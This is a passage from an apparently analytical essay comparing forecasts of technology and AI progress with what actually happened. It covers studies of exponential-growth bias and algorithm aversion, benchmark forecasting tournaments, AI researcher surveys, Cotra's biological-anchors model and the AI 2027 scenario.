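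Later work confirmed the basic result but narrowed it. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in graphs. The participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale, on which steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, reduces the error. People also seem to have little idea when they need help. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, offered participants help with the arithmetic and found that the amount they would pay for it was hardly related to how much it helped them.

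A low estimate can be reasonable, because real growth eventually slows. No pollution index could keep multiplying by 2.7 every year, and someone who expected the yearly growth factor to drop to 1.7 would have answered with about a tenth of the "correct" figure. Extrapolating the past growth of solar output gave a forecast that was far too high. Because the experiments counted continued exponential growth as correct by definition, they show that people extend a curve badly without testing whether extending it perfectly would make their forecasts more accurate.

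Professional forecasters also rarely need to extend curves by eye. The energy modellers who overestimated the cost of solar power used equations, and their errors came largely from the limits they added. Intuition might have made those limits seem more plausible, but no experiment has tested that.

### Judging machines by their mistakes

The reliability objection usually begins when someone sees a machine fail. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people respond to such failures in five studies with more than 2,000 participants. In three studies, people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks. Some participants saw the model's results, some saw a person's, some saw both and some saw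 neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or a person's.

People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and at least about 90% larger in the airline task. In the first study, most participants who had not seen the model at work chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had seen it did. Even people who had watched the model outperform the human were less willing to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

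Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seemed to find the opposite, which they called *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guesses. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had. The results were similar when participants predicted the popularity of songs and whether one person would be attracted to another.

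Logg's and Dietvorst's results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and most of Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model before they saw it at work. People may start with high expectations of machines and react strongly when one falls short. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found no difference in how much people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared after people saw the advisers err, but disappeared if the adviser visibly learned from experience. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals gave less weight to algorithmic advice than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

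Losing confidence in a machine after a mistake can be sensible. If a human driver misjudges a junction, the mistake shows little about other drivers, but if a driverless car misjudges one, every car with the same software may make the same mistake. This doesn't justify the loss of confidence among Dietvorst's participants, who had direct evidence that the model's average error was lower. It does apply to a new technology whose overall failure rate nobody knows yet.

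In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. A forecaster who has watched people reject a fully automatic machine should therefore be careful about predicting that they will also reject one that leaves them the final say.

### How safe people want driverless cars to be

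Surveys on self-driving cars measure the required standard more directly. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for ordinary cars and others for self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary cars for the same share of people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

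Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes, which would make its cars about 5.5 times as safe by that measure, already enough to meet the lower of these standards. That is far short of a hundredfold reduction, and the public's standard might also rise as safer cars become normal.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants to find out why people want self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver. One reason was aversion to algorithms. Another was that people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only as safe as the average driver seems less safe to them than driving themselves.

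Many drivers who think they are safer than average could be right. Suppose nine drivers each have one crash per million miles and a tenth, who often drives drunk, has 11. The average is two, so nine of the ten are safer than average. A car with the average crash rate would double the risk for those nine. If all ten drivers used it, the total number of crashes would stay the same, and if only the drunk driver used it, crashes would fall sharply. Asking whether the car is safer than "a human driver" ignores which drivers it would replace.

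The strict standards people set in surveys also don't necessarily predict what they will do. Someone may say a driverless car must be a hundred times safer than a human driver and still take a driverless taxi because it is cheap and arrives first. But surveys like these may be a good guide to how voters and regulators will react after an accident, and that reaction can decide whether the taxis keep their permits.

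### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper mainly about whether to enhance human intelligence, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status-quo bias. The test applies to people who think that increasing something would be bad. If they also think that decreasing it would be bad, they are claiming that the present level happens to be about the best one, and they should explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they favour the present level only because it is the present one.

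A choice between two technologies can't be adjusted by degrees, but we can imagine swapping which one is already in use. Suppose driverless taxis already carried a city's passengers, and a company proposed to replace them with human drivers, who get tired, look at their phones and sometimes drink. Would the city accept those drivers, with the crash rate they have today? Someone who would reject driverless taxis now and would also reject human drivers in the imagined city is choosing whatever is already in use rather than the safer option.

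The test doesn't always favour the new technology. In the earlier example of copying numbers into a database, the clerk was the better choice for drug doses and the machine for survey forms. A hospital that already used the machine alone for drug doses would have good reason to bring in the clerk, so the complaint about the machine's errors passes the test. The same complaint fails for survey forms, because no office already using the machine for them would switch to the clerk.

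People can also have good reasons to refuse a change in either direction, because switching costs money and the consequences are uncertain. Bostrom and Ord accept such reasons, and offer a second version of the test that helps to separate them from bias. Suppose a disease kills a city's horses and forces it to use electric cabs. If residents wouldn't want to go back once healthy horses were available, even after allowing for the cost of a second change, there was probably a good case for electric cabs before the disease.

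*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) questions whether people should try to remove status-quo bias, since the feelings behind it may have some lasting adaptive value. An old practice can have benefits that nobody has written down, such as the help a taxi driver gives a frail passenger in getting to the door. That is a reason to look for such benefits before comparing the old practice with a new one, though a benefit that nobody can find after looking should count for much less.

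The reversal test evaluates a choice without predicting what people will choose. A city could fail the test and still refuse driverless taxis for 20 years, and a forecaster who predicted the refusal would be right. The test is most useful for checking the premise that a new technology's results aren't good enough for its users. Anyone who relies on that premise should be able to say whether what people use now would meet the same standard.

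### When expecting little change is sound

Few experiments have asked people to forecast real technologies and then compared the forecasts with what happened. Wagenaar and Sagaria used invented numbers, Dietvorst and colleagues asked about students and airline passengers, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked people to make choices rather than forecasts. These biases are therefore a plausible but unestablished explanation for why people dismissed mobile phones or solar power.

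Good evidence also supports expecting little change. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock scored roughly 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. Many questions had three possible answers: no change, an increase or a decrease. On average, the experts did no better than simple rules, such as extending the recent rate of change. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory, but they didn't beat the best statistical rules. Anyone who calls a cautious forecast biased should first check whether bolder forecasts on similar questions have done better.

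Tetlock's result supports simple rules in general, not just the rule that nothing changes. For a technology with a measured trend, extending the trend is just as simple and gives a very different answer. If a machine's performance improves by 30% a year, a forecast of no change is too low by a factor of 1.3 after one year and almost 14 after ten. Researchers have used no-change rules as a comparison for the AI questions in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

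When there is no trend to extend, a sensible forecast starts with how often similar changes have happened. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner advise forecasters to start with this rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. If a certain kind of new technology displaces the established one in 5% of the years in which they compete, a forecast of "not next year" is right 95% of the time. But the established technology has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 such years, so a forecast of "not in the next 20 years" would probably be wrong.

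Expecting little change becomes a bias when the forecaster stops responding to evidence. A forecaster might give a technology a 5% chance of success within ten years because it fails once in every hundred uses. If engineers then cut failures to one in a thousand, the estimate should rise, unless the forecaster had expected the improvement or has another reason for doubt. Someone who stays at 5% and raises a new objection after each improvement was probably not relying on the failure rate. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down beforehand what failure rate would change their minds, and whether the existing technology achieves it.

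## Surveys and tournaments on AI progress, checked against outcomes

Psychologists have seldom asked people to forecast real technologies, but since 2019 several organisations have done so for AI. They put precisely worded questions to large groups and recorded the answers before anyone knew the outcomes. Most of the questions are about benchmarks, sets of problems researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, though some have overestimated it.

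### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

One benchmark was MATH, a collection of competition problems that Steinhardt's own group had compiled. The best AI system then solved 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the actual result was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025, so their signed error was about −3 years. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

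They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, where they expected 57% and AI reached 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected in recognising actions in videos, but slower on a test of pictures altered to fool the system. That last test measures how well a system copes with bad conditions, so it is closer to reliability than the other three are. Here the forecasters were too pessimistic about capability and too optimistic about reliability, though a single result is weak evidence.

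The size of the error in the MATH forecast depended on luck. Google published the record-breaking system, Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Benchmark records can stay unchanged for months and then jump, so a forecast for a single day can look much better or worse than the reasoning behind it.

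The Hypermind platform may also have contributed by limiting how wide a range of scores people could predict. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought a wider range might have fixed his MMLU forecast but probably not his MATH one. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without this limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

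A year later the forecasters did better on MATH, though some overcorrected. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, near the middle of the range Steinhardt had himself forecast. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was 76.3%, according to the site's question page, and the result fell below the middle half of the crowd's range. On MMLU, however, Hypermind's forecasters were far too low for the second year running.

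Whether the Metaculus crowd was too high on MATH depends on which methods the rules allow. Steinhardt explained in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the paper that set the record also contained a method that scored about 10% higher, but that method's training data broke the rules. If it had counted, the crowd's median would have been slightly too low. Soon after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a system that could run code, and readers argued about whether that should count. One objected that with a powerful calculator, a system can try a thousand answers instead of solving the problem.

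### Mixed results on Metaculus

An earlier set of Metaculus questions gives some evidence that forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, with due dates from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 with clear outcomes and found no overall bias in either direction.

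That average combined two opposite errors. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance. Its overestimates were often large.

Prieto questioned whether all of these measures had much to do with AI progress. One group of questions concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so they are a poor guide to how accurate forecasts about later years are. But they show that people can underestimate what AI will be able to do while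 overestimating the activity around it.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends, and 38 now have known outcomes. The table shows the average chance each group gave to four results in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

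| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of about 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% about 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Good forecasters sometimes give a low probability to an event that happens, but here it happened four times. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all of them occurring would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'.

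The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four happening would have equaled the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The four misses are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, but even under this most generous assumption, the superforecasters had considered what happened very unlikely.

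Some of the superforecasters' error came from out-of-date knowledge. In the first stage of the tournament, they were 95% confident that the MATH score would be at most 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% around the time they were answering, and they raised their forecasts sharply in the later stage. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have started with better forecasts simply because they had already heard about Minerva.

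Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, about 60 times the actual amount.

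The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from general optimism about their own subject, as well as from knowledge of it. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on MATH, so its good overall score does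 not make it a sensible rule for AI benchmarks.

### AI researchers and famous mathematics problems

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it wrote to almost 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the analysis covers 1,580 respondents.

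The researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd adds that AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

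If the solution is correct, the signed error is about −28 years on a forecast that looked 30 years ahead. Mullins's scoring rule would have allowed a margin of nine years, so the forecast would have counted as a hit from 2045 onwards. This result was one of many. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and in July AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had checked the Jacobian result by the next morning. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

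In the survey's best-known question, researchers estimate when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. People who use all the available evidence should be about as likely to move a forecast later as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so the total shift of 19 years is better evidence that the early answers were too late, although the group of researchers who answered changed each time.

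It is hard to know what the researchers expected, because their answers depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098, compared with 2042 when the question was about tasks. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is difficult to explain. The single dates also depend partly on the analysts' judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

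The people who replied may not have been typical either. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used. If staff at these companies knew about progress that outsiders had not yet seen, having too few of them would have made the forecast dates later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which could bias the forecasts in the other direction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, but this does not rule out bias from the much larger number who never started.

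### The 2025 survey that was mostly right

The newsletter AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast how AI would progress during 2025, and 421 people took part. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were therefore much more optimistic than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The table gives results from Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the survey.

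| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
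| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They had good reasons to expect high scores, such as the effort AI companies put into this test and the tendency of scores to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI found no clear reason why the score stayed near 80%. Flawed questions probably do not explain it, since different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

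The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but partly because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was roughly 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. People who had seen the jump seem to have expected more like it.

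People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate at predicting benchmark scores than people who expected it later. A forecaster's accuracy about next year's scores therefore tells us little about how reliable their longer-term views are. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no connection with beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

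The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. Part of the error came from the organisers' starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Among participants who gave 80% confidence ranges, 58% had a revenue range that included the outcome, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

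The forecasters also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

A year of fairly accurate forecasts did not guarantee another. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, published new predictions in January 2026. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious. During the summer she decided that AI had also surpassed her prediction about papers in top mathematics journals, although that case was less clear on a closer look.

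### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel of 339 experts every month, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. It asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so careless answers are unlikely to explain much of the results.

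The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected 90% or more. According to Todd, who is on the panel, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, more than four years before the question's deadline. He had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, a score AI passed a year early.

The panel also forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025 the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%. But a reader of the institute's article pointed out that the section had only 15 problems,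 so each correct answer adds nearly seven percentage points. The forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The reader added that earlier models had between them already solved three. The forecast was still clearly too low, but the difference between 14% and 33% makes the error look larger than it was.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most panellists also expected people to use AI for about 4% of their work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The organisers may have caused part of that error by telling panellists that the figure for late 2024 was 2%, which came from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%. Anyone who reached 4% by expecting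 the share to double would have been misled by the starting point.

The experts expected AI to solve a Millennium problem much sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey did. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because the experts' question also counted substantial help and they answered it at least six months later. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

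Scoring the panel this early exaggerates how consistently it was too cautious. A forecast of 75% by 2030 proves too low as soon as a system scores higher, but nobody can show it was too high until 2030 is over. The median expert also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and people to use AI in 18% of working hours. If those forecasts are too optimistic, we won't know for years. This reverses the problem with signed error in old forecasts, which left out predictions that never came true.

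Todd's selection of results needs similar care because he had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and results that came sooner than expected support his general view. But he also reports forecasts that did well and others that may have been too high, such as $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

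Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster AI progress of the past year or so would last. Second, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued.

This may have been reasonable. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year and then rises by 20, and a forecaster thinks either pace is equally likely to continue. A forecast of 15 points keeps the likely error small, but it will be wrong whichever pace continues. If hundreds of people reason the same way, they will all be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. A forecast with two clusters of outcomes, one around 10 and one around 20, would be more informative. Lifland wanted to make that kind of forecast in Steinhardt's contest, but Hypermind's tools did not allow it.

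Todd's other reason is that he misjudged how percentages grow. A test score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and it often follows an S-shaped curve. Near the bottom of the curve, an increase from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who extends a straight line from those early scores will therefore expect far too little improvement.

Forecasters can allow for this by using the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction, and assuming that the odds grow by the same factor each year. If a score rises from 2% to 6% in a year, for example, the odds roughly triple. The two methods then give very different forecasts.

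| Years after the 6% score | Straight line | Constant growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 | 18% | 66% |
| 4 | 22% | 86% |

The mistake resembles the one in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments, where people badly underestimated exponential growth. But an S-shaped curve is only an assumption, and its steepness is hard to estimate from two early scores. Some of the people who predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified had explicitly argued that the score was on the steep part of such a curve.

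Many forecasters also relied on the base rate, meaning how often similar things had happened before. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years, a pace that implies about an 8% chance of anybody solving another within two years. Panellists who gave low forecasts often mentioned this record. It was a reasonable starting point, but it measured how quickly people solve such problems, so it was a good guide to AI only if AI was no better than people at mathematics and would not improve much.

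Superforecasters are accurate about politics partly because they expect little change, and this helped them with hydrogen and carbon capture. It would have helped less with AI benchmarks, where scores had already changed rapidly. One commenter on Steinhardt's results cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, on which scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters using a base rate from earlier benchmarks would have had reason to give much wider ranges for MATH.

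Some forecasters expected low scores on Cybench because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high ones, which might draw unwelcome scrutiny to their models' skill at breaking into computers. Others did not extend the existing trend and simply wrote that the test was hard.

### What benchmark scores can hide

Benchmarks make forecasts easy to score, but the tests change. A July 2025 update to OSWorld replaced or altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks use live websites, which can change. The year-end score of 72.6% therefore comes from a substantially different test from the one forecasters had in mind. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven original problems. For FrontierMath, the starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's highest figure for the same model was about 19%.

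A new version of a test can also change how fast AI appears to progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the results of seven systems on two versions of a test that measures how long a task AI can complete. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so four doublings, or a 16-fold increase, would become an increase of about 28-fold. A forecaster who had predicted the old measure perfectly would seem to have underestimated progress if judged by the new one. Because the comparison covered only seven systems, the true factor could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6.

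Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample came from the same testing programme. An error in its methods could affect all 52, so agreement among the results is less reassuring than it seems. But he chose the sample for a particular analysis, and other collections of AI results may be more varied.

Disputes about wording are harder to resolve than changes of version. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and reported a 23% chance of the fastest. Critics noticed that panellists had instead forecast what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A panellist who was certain that 23% would choose the fastest scenario would have given the same answer as one who thought this only slightly more likely than not. The institute changed its description of the result. Critics also complained that panellists could not choose a future with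 less progress than the slowest scenario, in which AI did about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day.

Even an accurate forecast of scores on a fair test may be a poor guide to how well AI does useful work. RE-Bench problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. The people who forecast RE-Bench and FrontierMath scores almost exactly underestimated 2025 revenue by nearly half, although this difference between tests and real work might have led someone to expect revenue to lag behind the scores. Customers were evidently willing to pay for systems that still failed about one in five of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

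## AI timelines from models, scenarios and public figures

Benchmark forecasts usually have a clear answer within a few years. The most quoted forecasts about AI concern a bigger and vaguer event, the arrival of machines that can do all or nearly all human work. Most of their deadlines are still years away, but some old ones have passed, and readers can check the inputs and early steps of newer forecasts.

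### From Simon to the 95 predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That deadline passed in 1985, and more than 40 years later no robot can reliably help an old person out of bed. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, about 29 years later than they predicted. They were right that computers would master chess, but a chess professional who retrained in 1958 because of their forecast would have given up most of a career unnecessarily.

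Many people have concluded that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. They usually cite *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which collected 95 predictions and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that expertise did not help.

The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained and both researchers agreed. Their data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, and treated the entry "expert authority" as meaning that the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong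 then compared people by what they did:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their predictions differ. Researchers working on general AI predicted the earliest dates, perhaps because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it. Public predictions also overrepresent people with something exciting to announce. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction.

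### Cotra's calculation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who later came third in the 2025 survey, wrote a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. In it she tried to calculate when a developer could afford enough computing to train "transformative" AI, meaning a system whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She began by estimating how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she used it as a guide in six ways. The table gives her central estimate and weight for each, according to a summary by Epoch AI.

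| Anchor | What training would have to match | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
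| Long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous activity since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

Next she estimated how fast developers would close the gap. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. She capped each trend, so that spending on a training run, for example, could not exceed 1% of the largest economy's output.

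Combining the two parts gave a probability for each year, including about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

A simplified version of the calculation shows which inputs mattered. Training GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and the medium-horizon anchor required 300 billion times as many. If price and spending follow Cotra's trends and algorithms improve by 30% a year, "effective" computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) grows about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 30 years, until 2050.

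The actual growth was far faster. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites John Crox's estimate of 10.7-fold a year, with developers using 3.6 times as much computing each year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. Most of the change in the forecast date comes from algorithms. If I change only their rate in the simplified version, the date moves from 2050 to 2035. Using the faster growth in computing as well moves it to 2031, although spending probably can't keep rising that fast until then.

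Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that, because researchers can aim at a narrow, well-defined task and nobody could yet do so for transformative AI. But later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become easy. Her ceilings, like the energy modellers' floors under solar costs, could only make the forecast progress slower.

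Cotra's broader premises held up well. AI did improve mainly because developers used more computing, and her forecasts of prices and spending were close. Astral Codex Ten considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but that judgement is based on newer forecasts, since the event has not happened. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold to AI able to automate most AI research.

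Another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Critics reply that if a model can give either 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition determines the result. They are largely right about the date, but Cotra's method let other people find the input that was wrong, while Simon's twenty-year forecast gave them nothing to check.

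### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published the scenario *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and three others at the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI agents are unreliable in 2025, AI takes over more and more programming in 2026, and during 2027 AI advances from fully automating coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021 covering the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period, though the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*.

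The scenario followed the single path its authors thought most likely, which can differ from a median forecast. Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030. His forecast may still be right if superintelligence does not arrive in 2027 and the scenario proves wrong.

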